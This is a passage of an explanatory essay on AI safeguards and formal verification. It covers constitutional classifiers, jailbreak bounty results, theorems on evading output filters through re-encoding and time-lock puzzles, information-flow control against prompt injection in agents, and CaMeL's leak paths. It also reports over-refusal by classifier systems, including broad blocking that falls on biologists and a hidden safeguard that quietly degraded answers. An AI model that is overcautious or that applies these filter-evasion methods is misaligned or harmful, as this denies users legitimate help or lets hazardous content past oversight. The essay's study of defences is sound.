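A company that keeps a model's weights private can use a second model to check its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such a checking model from a plain-language exclusion rule, called a constitution, that lists forbidden and allowed content. In an example about chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the allowed list includes common medications and high-school chemistry.

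A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. Software translates and rephrases these to produce more examples, and the developers add a set of harmless conversations. They then train one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. If the rules change, the developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

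To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. It offered rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. One later version refused over 95 percent of a set of test attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

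One tester seemed to succeed against the prototype. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the answers, but a bug in the surrounding software then let up to 128 more tokens through, which a better classifier would not have prevented.

Neither of the two classifiers judged an answer together with the request that produced it, which was a weakness. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a single classifier that does. It was more robust but used more compute, so they added a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the main model's activations whether an exchange is harmful. The probe checks every exchange with almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier.

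The table compares four versions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The first row shows a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, which refuses less than the original did.

| Version | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
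| One classifier for both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last version would have refused one in 2,000 requests from real users in December 2025. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most one in 2,000. But this is an average over all users, and most people never ask about pathogens or nerve agents. If one request in 200 came from biologists and chemists, and all the refused requests were theirs, that version would have refused one in ten of their requests.

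The figures for flaws are less certain. Testers found only one flaw in the last version in about 198,000 attempts. Even if that version were no better than the first, they would have had roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none in that many independent attempts. Volunteers for such tests may also not be the most dangerous attackers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

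### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it released a model of that strength to the public. Anthropic offers this model under two names. Mythos 5 goes to approved organisations with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is open to everyone, but its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

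Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and search results. This addresses a gap in data filtering, since a model trained on filtered data can still use a hazardous paper that someone puts in its context window.

At launch, the weaker model was used in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but it handled most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such broad blocking as a safety margin. The classifiers are designed to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. In the terms used earlier for training data, the company accepted low precision to get high recall.

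In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, such as interpreting laboratory results, and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85 percent fewer biology requests then went to a weaker model. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so patients and students gained the most, and professional biologists, whose questions most resemble an attacker's, gained much less. One would expect the remaining restrictions to fall on biologists, given the theorem showing that a model's usefulness is limited when honest and harmful questions overlap.

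Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a rare measurement of how much safeguards lower a model's performance. Fable 5.1, the next version, scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, with its safeguards on. Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9 percent. The gap is probably larger for work in the restricted fields.

Safeguards like these also hinder outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model. A poor answer to a question about viruses may therefore reveal nothing about the knowledge in the stronger model.

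Fable 5's safeguards were at first hidden from users for one subject, the development of frontier language models. Open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected sharply (Fortune, 2026), and the company made the safeguards visible. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower. It conceded that hiding the safeguards was "the wrong tradeoff".

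A hidden safeguard comes closer to the indistinguishability that a strict database censor must achieve. In a commercial chatbot, though, this could mean giving paying customers a worse answer and letting them believe it is the model's best.

### Checking who is asking

A company can also vary its safeguards by customer. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. It developed the biology programme with the US government. Approved life scientists still have a filter, but it is designed for professional research, and the safeguards for other subjects stay in place.

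The US government asked OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, which cites Reuters. OpenAI first offered the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities.

A rule about who may use a model works only if the company can tell who its customers are. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* notes that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

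The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. In September, after further changes, Anthropic reported that its security safeguards intervened about 60 percent less often.

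Without verification, one person can pose as many customers. Anthropic reports that people who try to copy its models through distillation often use thousands of fake accounts. They can then release the copy without adequate safeguards. A filter that examines one conversation at a time may miss this copying, or small leaks that add up across many answers. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic began to keep all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

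### Whether an answer could be in code

Could a company build a filter that never lets a forbidden answer through? Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter on answers alone cannot do this unless it blocks everything. Their theorem has four premises:

- The model's answers have a maximum length, so the number of possible answers is finite.
- Meaning survives re-encoding. If an answer is forbidden, every reversible re-encoding of it is also forbidden when the user knows how to decode it.
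- The model can apply any re-encoding that the user describes.
- The user might know any decoding rule whatsoever, and the filter can't tell which.

From these it follows that the filter must permit every possible answer or none.

The proof works by swapping a forbidden string with a permitted one. Suppose a filter forbids "Hillary and Tenzing" and permits "Rain is likely". One reversible re-encoding swaps these two strings and leaves all others unchanged. The model could have produced "Rain is likely" by applying this re-encoding to "Hillary and Tenzing", and the user might know how to reverse it. By the second premise, the filter must forbid "Rain is likely" too. The same argument applies to every other permitted string, so a filter that forbids any string must forbid them all.

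The reasoning is valid, but the second and fourth premises are doubtful when taken together. A user can decode "Rain is likely" only with a rule that pairs it with "Hillary and Tenzing", and that rule already contains the names, so the forecast adds nothing. In Dwork and Naor's proof about databases, the clue was almost useless without the database, but here the rule may be enough on its own.

A codebook might instead list several candidates without marking the right one. Suppose "rain" stands for Hillary and "sun" for George Mallory, who died on Everest in 1924. The user learns something about Everest if the model picks its forecast according to who climbed the mountain first, but nothing if it is only forecasting the weather. What the user learns from an answer depends on how the model chose it and on what the user already knew, and a filter that checks only the answer has access to neither.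 The leakage measure in later work by Glukhov, Han and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it compares the user's beliefs before and after the answer.

The conclusion also weakens if users know only certain rules. Two strings belong to the same family if some sequence of known rules turns one into the other, and the second premise requires the filter to treat all members of a family alike. If users can apply every reversible rule, all strings form one family, so the filter must permit everything or nothing. If users know only how to shift each letter by a fixed number of places, a family contains at most 26 strings, and hardly any family contains two readable sentences. The filter could then permit harmless sentences and still block the forbidden ones in every shifted form. Filtering is harder in practice because more elaborate rules can produce ordinary-looking text, but the all-or-nothing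 result holds only if users can apply arbitrary rules.

The third premise has become more plausible since 2023, when models often made mistakes when following such instructions. Disguise still reduces accuracy, though. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two kinds of disguise, and its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other.

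Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover filters that read the request and the answer together. They argue that such a filter would still have to predict what a program will do, which is undecidable, and could still miss harmless pieces that a user assembles into something harmful. They did not consider filters that use a model's internal activations. Anthropic's newer system reads the request and the answer together and also uses internal activations.

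They suggest that companies treat withholding as a computer security problem and adapt methods such as access control. A company could also restrict the model to a list of requests and answers that people approved in advance. It could then check every pair and, in principle, every combination of pairs. This would give an exact guarantee, but the model would become little more than a very large lookup table.

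### Puzzles that a fast filter cannot solve

Ball and colleagues ask whether a filter can recognise harmful prompts before the model answers them. Their main theorem starts from these premises:

- The developer has a powerful model that it doesn't trust, and some prompts make this model produce harmful answers.
- A simple program can generate a wide variety of innocent prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
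- The filter can learn from the model's answers during training, but it can't see the model's weights, and it runs much faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

They prove that for any such program, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for that model which no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve. Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced the idea in 1996 as a way to send a message that can't be read until later. Their version relies on repeated squaring. For example, starting with 2 and squaring it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77, gives 16. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up.

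The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which gives them a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times is the same as raising it to the power 1,024. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, they can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. A real puzzle replaces 77 with the product of two enormous primes, so nobody else can find the shortcut in a reasonable time.

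In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to a puzzle decrypts it, then hides both in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. The filter must return a result much sooner, before it can solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

No company sells a model like this. Ball and colleagues construct it to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and act on what it finds, and they accept that its behaviour may be "contrived". The theorem therefore shows that no fast external filter is safe for every possible model, but not that a filter must fail on Claude or GPT. The premise that the filter is faster than the model is more realistic, because a filter that used as much computation as the model would roughly double the computation needed for every answer.

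Two further theorems allow the filter much more time, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. A fourth covers filters that check both the prompt and the answer. Its proof defines harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle that would take any practical filter too long. Ball and colleagues note that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. A filter can easily check whether an answer names the first people to climb Everest, but judging whether a proposed experiment would make a virus more transmissible is much harder. The fourth theorem is therefore closer to the real difficulty of filtering answers about such experiments.

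All these results depend on cryptographic assumptions. A fast way to factor large numbers would give everyone the shortcut in Rivest's puzzle, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could provide one. Newer puzzles rely on another mathematical problem, learning with errors, which may withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that experts can be wrong about which problems are hard. If an assumption failed, the proof would no longer hold, but developers would still have no guarantee that their filters work.

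### Judgment inside the model

Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. In their view, developers can't make an untrusted model safe with filters that have no access to its internals. They apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to have a cautious AI with no goals of its own check a more powerful one. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guard has to be just as intelligent.

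The theorems support part of this conclusion, that no external filter is guaranteed to work for all models. They don't show that putting judgment inside the model works any better. Refusal training is one way to put it there, and it is easy to undo once someone has the weights.

The probe in Anthropic's newer system falls between the two, since it is separate from the model but reads its activations. The theorem about prompts therefore doesn't cover it. Once the model in the proof has solved its puzzle, the harmful request is present somewhere in its computation, where a probe might detect it, though nobody has proved that it would. Glukhov and colleagues warn that it could be hard to guarantee that methods based on a model's internals reliably detect harmful behaviour.

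A worst-case theorem also doesn't measure how well a deployed filter performs. Virus scanners catch much malicious software, even though no scanner can correctly judge every program. Ball and colleagues reply that flaws which once seemed artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, someone stole more than $60 million on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by exploiting a weakness in its programs that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Such attacks are a good reason to take contrived cases seriously, but they don't show how often a given filter will fail.

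Developers have to rely on tests for that. The one high-risk flaw in Cunningham and colleagues' final system took 30 hours to find. Outside testers who spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a reward programme found no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and it aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. Tests can provide evidence about whether it has met that aim, but only for the methods tried and the version tested.

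## What a formal proof about a system establishes

Unlike a test, a formal proof can cover every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the system, so its guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the description matches it.

### Model, specification and proof

A verified claim consists of a model of how the system behaves, a specification, and a proof that anything that behaves like the model meets the specification. The Purdue lecture notes *Noninterference* divide the work of a security proof into four stages: identifying people's security needs, expressing them as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and verifying that it meets the requirement, which is the only purely mathematical stage.

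A proof about a system can be valid even if its model of the system is wrong. Suppose a programmer proves that adding 1 to a positive whole number always gives a positive number. This is true in arithmetic, but many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, and in those programs 2,147,483,647 + 1 can come out as −2,147,483,648.

The specification can also be wrong. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order, but forgets to require that the list contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification.

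Finally, the program that checks the proof can have bugs. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean check every step of a proof mechanically. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in its checker, and links to two investigations of such bugs from August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. Lean's official checker verified that proof, so users who rely on it still have to trust the official checker, but a false proof would now have to pass several checkers.

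Software that checks whether systems meet a specification is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. For example, a checker meant to rule out division by zero might approve only programs that test every divisor for zero before dividing. This checker is sound, because no approved program will divide by zero. It is not complete, because it rejects a harmless program that divides by x² + 1 without a test. For most interesting properties of programs, no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete.

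### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the team verified 7,500 lines of the C. The proof took 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. About 12 of those went into verifying the kernel itself.

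That proof showed that the C code does only what a more abstract description of the kernel allows. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues then proved in *seL4* (2013) that the kernel enforces limits on information flow between programs. Their proof applies to the C code, by then 8,830 lines, and assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

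Each type of processor needs its own proofs. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) announced that it had finished the confidentiality proof for seL4 on 64-bit ARM processors. Under the stated assumptions, a program running on the kernel can't learn information it isn't authorised to learn.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. Its developers proved that the machine code behaves as the C program prescribes. The proof is 100,000 lines of Coq and took six person-years, according to AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*. It doesn't cover C programs that do something the language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero.

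Testing supports the proof. The seL4 project's website quotes a study of C compilers in which researchers used about six years of processor time to look for wrong-code errors in CompCert. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which they found no such errors. In March 2026, CompCert passed the qualification process for use in a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

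### Failures outside the model

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can work out what that data was by measuring which later operations run faster.

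Spectre doesn't contradict the seL4 proofs, which assume that the hardware is correct and describe what a program can read from memory, not how long each operation takes. A processor with this flaw still computes every final result correctly, but it leaks information through timing, which the proofs' model leaves out. Researchers have been trying to add timing to the model. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) presents work on "time protection", which is meant to stop programs from learning about each other through the timing of shared hardware.

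Ordinary software around a verified part can also fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that spread work over several computers and had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them return wrong results. On a system safety mailing list, José Miguel Faria (2017) quotes the study's finding that these bugs were in the specifications, the tools, and the code connecting the verified part to the rest of the system, and that more than eight months of searching turned up none in the verified protocols.

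MIT's teaching notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification may guarantee too little or too much, and give the example of whether a request should run at most once. A network can deliver the same message twice. If a payment system's specification omits "at most once", a system proven to meet it could still charge a customer twice.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference, the property that the strictest database censors resemble, in 1982. In its general form, as SRI, the institute where researchers developed the theory, explains, nothing that one part of a system does can influence what another part later sees. For stored data, the definition compares two runs of the same system. Let P be the public data, H and H′ any two versions of the secret data, and Q any sequence of questions from an uncleared user. Noninterference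 requires that

output(P, H, Q) = output(P, H′, Q)

Many other security rules concern one run at a time. For example, a single transcript can show that an assistant has broken the rule "The assistant never prints a document marked secret." *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* explains that engineers can't capture confidentiality by outlawing certain behaviours.

Suppose an assistant replies "No results" when the secret store has nothing on a subject, and "No results found" when it has something. Either reply looks harmless in a transcript, but the difference between them reveals whether the store covers the subject. To detect the leak, an observer has to know what the assistant would have replied if the store's contents had been different.

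A tester may catch a leak by running the system twice with different secrets. But if the secret store could contain any subset of 20 documents, there are about a million possible stores to compare for every sequence of questions. A proof covers all of them by showing that the secret data never reaches the output.

### An assistant with two document stores

Suppose a research institute runs an assistant with a public document store and a hazardous one. For each question, a small gate program takes these steps:

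1. It checks the user's login against a list of cleared users.
2. It searches both stores for a cleared user, and only the public store for anyone else.
3. It puts the question and the search results into an empty context window, runs the model and returns the answer.

Let q be a question from an uncleared user, w the model's weights, and r the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. Then

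answer = model(w, q, search(P, q), r)

The hazardous store, H, doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so replacing it with any other store leaves every term, and therefore the answer, unchanged. This proves noninterference for one question, and the same argument covers each further question in a conversation.

The proof treats the model as an unknown function, so it holds for a model of any size and doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. An engineer has to verify only the gate, the search program and the mechanism that separates the two stores, which could be a kernel such as seL4.

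Small design choices can break this argument. Many search engines rank results partly by how rare each word is across the whole collection. If both stores share one index, adding hazardous documents can change the order of the public results. The assistant might also save cleared users' conversations and draw on them later, or let cleared users copy text into the public store. A proof attempt would expose these flaws if the model of the system included the index, the saved conversations and the copying. If the model left them out, the proof would succeed even though the assistant still leaked.

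Even with a perfect gate, the proof doesn't establish that uncleared users can't get the hazardous information, because the model may already have it in its weights. Suppose the restricted store contains only a report on the 1953 Everest expedition. With the same gate and the same proof, an uncleared user won't learn who first climbed the mountain if the institute uses talkie, but will if it uses a present-day model, which has the names in its weights.

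The public store can also imply what the hazardous store contains. If the public store holds A and B from the earlier knowledge base, a user can infer S from them without access to the hazardous store.

The institute can therefore prove that uncleared users learn nothing from this store, but not that they can't learn X from the assistant. The narrower claim is still useful, because it is the part of EleutherAI's suggested arrangement, a filtered model with a restricted database, that someone could prove. Testing would still be needed to check whether the filtered model lacks that knowledge.

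### Tracking information through AI agents

A gate controls who gets in, but not what an assistant does with a hazardous document after reading it for a cleared user. The assistant could, for example, email a summary to somebody else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding information-flow control, in which software labels data and tracks those labels through the system.

*SPA* (2026) describes how a system called FIDES does this for AI agents. FIDES gives data one label for how secret it is and another for how far to trust it. It then combines the labels of everything the planning model has read into one label for the model's context. So if an assistant reads one hazardous document among twenty public ones, the software has to treat everything the assistant writes afterwards as hazardous.

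More precise tracking is difficult because a language model mixes all the text in its context. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that calculating how labels should pass through a model is an open challenge. *GIF* (2026) argues that strict noninterference is too strong a goal inside a single context, since any token may weakly affect any later one. It proposes measuring how much information passes from one stretch of text to another and intervening when a lot does. Like Glukhov and colleagues' measure of partial leaks, this gives up the all-or-nothing guarantee.

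In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for AI agents in which every value carries a label. They proved a version of noninterference for all programs in the language, including programs that a model writes while running. The proof is in Lean and covers the software that calls the model. Because models choose words at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of outputs. It does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes.

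The paper also uses CaMeL, an earlier system, to show why tracking labels during a single run can fail. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a bank customer is rich. In simplified form, the attacker's program sets a public variable, "rich", to true, then changes it to false if the secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that change, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on "rich" and so reveals that the balance is high. To detect the leak, CaMeL would have to consider the change that the program skipped.

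A second leak came from a loop that reran programs the security policy had blocked. This loop was outside the tracked part of CaMeL. Whether a run was blocked could reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker could repeat this until they had the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in their language on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with CaMeL's policy checks off, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, because a policy may permit the action an attacker wants.

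*APPA* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 1,320 guarded trials of another system, which completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of its tasks. Even if the trials were a fair sample of real attacks, this result would be compatible with an attack success rate of about 1 in 440, and real attackers also adapt to the system they face.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

None of these proofs covers what happens inside the model. Proofs about neural networks themselves usually concern small changes to an input. For example, a verifier might prove that an image classifier gives a photograph the same label as long as no colour value in any pixel changes by more than 1 part in 255. This proof covers more images than anyone could test, but it doesn't show that the label is correct.

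Even checking simple input-output properties of a neural network is hard. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output a number unchanged if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but with every known method, finding one or showing that none exists can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

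A small example shows why. The logical condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", where each x is 0 (false) or 1 (true), has the same value as

1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

This is 0 when x₃ is 1 and the other two are 0, and 1 in every other case. A network can add up many such terms, and the sum reaches its maximum only if some choice of inputs satisfies all the conditions at once. Deciding whether such a choice exists is an NP-complete problem called 3-SAT, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network reaches its maximum could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

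The result concerns the worst case, but verifiers do well on many practical problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table describes some of the competition's problems.

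| Task | Parameters in the network | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft on how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice, over ranges of five inputs |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 |
| Classifying images with VGG-16 | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one pixel and the whole image |
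| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Same label throughout a region containing known paraphrases |

Llama-3-8B, one of the smaller models in the unlearning experiments, has about 58 times as many parameters as VGG-16. The competition's transformers were closer in design to a language model but had only two or three layers.

The sentence classifiers most closely resemble a filter for hazardous questions. Their designers used data about harmful medical advice and about whether a chatbot admits to being a machine. They used a language model to turn each sentence and each of its paraphrases into 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. A verifier then tried to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The guarantee doesn't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers, or paraphrases that fall outside the box, which an attacker can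 look for.

The verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed program that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network.

Researchers have begun to apply such methods to small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds how the internal processing of BERT-tiny and GPT-2 can change for inputs near a given one. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the main verification methods still apply only to small networks, though checking individual properties may become feasible for models with billions of parameters. It also notes that nobody has an adequate mathematical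 model of changes in meaning. Verifying an exclusion rule would require such a model, because the rule concerns meaning, and a faster verifier would not supply it.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has sharply reduced the human work needed to prove things about ordinary software. Earlier AI systems typically proved 12 to 48 percent of the theorems researchers gave them in the proof assistant Coq. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 choose its own approach to each theorem, gave it up to thirty attempts, and returned the proof assistant's error messages after each failure. Claude proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that share memory, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries. Human experts can spend hours or days on one such theorem. However, human experts had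 already written the statements Claude proved.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

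According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but it may still return the wrong answer.

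*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering the behaviour of an entire Linux program on the processors found in most PCs. The company produced the proof with leading AI models and expert guidance. AI also writes verification tools. Over two months, Claude wrote most of the program that came second in the neural-network competition.

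### Is specification now the main cost?

Several people who work on verification think that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue this in *The proof is in the spec*, though they work for a company that sells such expertise and so have an interest in the conclusion. Keles (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Nobody needs to read a proof that a machine has checked, but somebody still has to review the definitions, the model and the checker. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

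The library project shows how a specification can take little work to write. The team converted existing automated tests into specifications, which was possible because "does not crash" means much the same for every program. For zlib, a compression method in Linux, Claude proved that the code follows a published standard. Engineers had written that standard long before, so most of the specification work was already done.

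Most rules about how a program should work are never written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses bugs that break these implicit rules. Automated tools rarely detect them because the program doesn't crash. AI can help write the rules down. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) generates specifications automatically from programming problems, but notes that this helps only if the specifications capture the intended behaviour. Someone who knows what was intended has to judge whether they do.

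Some evidence suggests that proof work still takes effort. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that much of the effort in Lean goes into choosing abstractions and rewriting earlier definitions rather than proving individual theorems. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes proofs of more than thirty algorithms, but its ten-step process still includes testing and human review. Some of this work involves deciding how to describe the system, which fits the view that the proof is no longer the hard part.

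Specification and modelling now seem to be the main human work in verifying software of moderate size, unless a standard already exists or a generic property is enough. Noninterference is a generic property, so an institute with two document stores could use it almost unchanged. The institute would still have to decide which documents belong in the hazardous store, and a proof about the gate would remain valid even if the institute misfiled one.

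## Why ignorance and silence are hard to prove in an open domain

Developers usually want to claim more than the research institute could prove about its two document stores. "This model does not know X" and "this system will never reveal X" are claims about everything stored in the weights and everything anyone might ask. Biology, chemistry and computer security are open domains, which have no fixed list of facts, questions or uses. Three arguments suggest that nobody can prove such claims in these domains: no algorithm can verify them for every program, no formal statement captures the meaning of "hazardous", and systems and their users keep changing.

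### No checker works for every program

The argument from undecidability has three premises:

1. Language models can write programs, and some programs are hazardous because of what they do when someone runs them.
2. A filter that never makes a mistake would have to work out what any given program does.
3. No algorithm can do this for every program.

The third premise is a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953. It covers any property of a program's behaviour (what it outputs for each input) that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, a computer can easily check whether a program is under 100 lines long.

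An example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints "Hillary and Tenzing". For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M, hides M's output, and then prints the two names. The new program prints the names if and only if M finishes, so the checker would also determine whether M finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every M. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

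In their 2023 paper on censorship, Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that no filter can block every program that behaves like malware and no others, because no algorithm can decide such a property of behaviour for all programs. They extend the point to prompts, since a user can give a model instructions that amount to a program, and sometimes the only way to find out what they produce is to run the model.

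Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues give a similar proof about a superintelligent program that can carry out any computation and contains an instruction that harms people. Deciding whether the program will ever reach that instruction is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes. From this proof, Haider draws the broader conclusion in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete containment is impossible and that researchers should work on managing the risk instead.

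The theorems rule out only a universal method, not a proof about one particular system. A program that only prints "Rain is likely" never prints the two names, and the seL4 team proved far harder things about thousands of lines of code. The proof about the institute's gate did not simulate the model at all, although Haider writes that effective containment would require simulating the AI in all possible situations.

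A checker can also reject any output it can't prove safe. For example, a company could let its chatbot give the public only programs written in a language with no commands for using the network or changing files. This rule is easy to check and would block most malware, but it would also block many useful programs.

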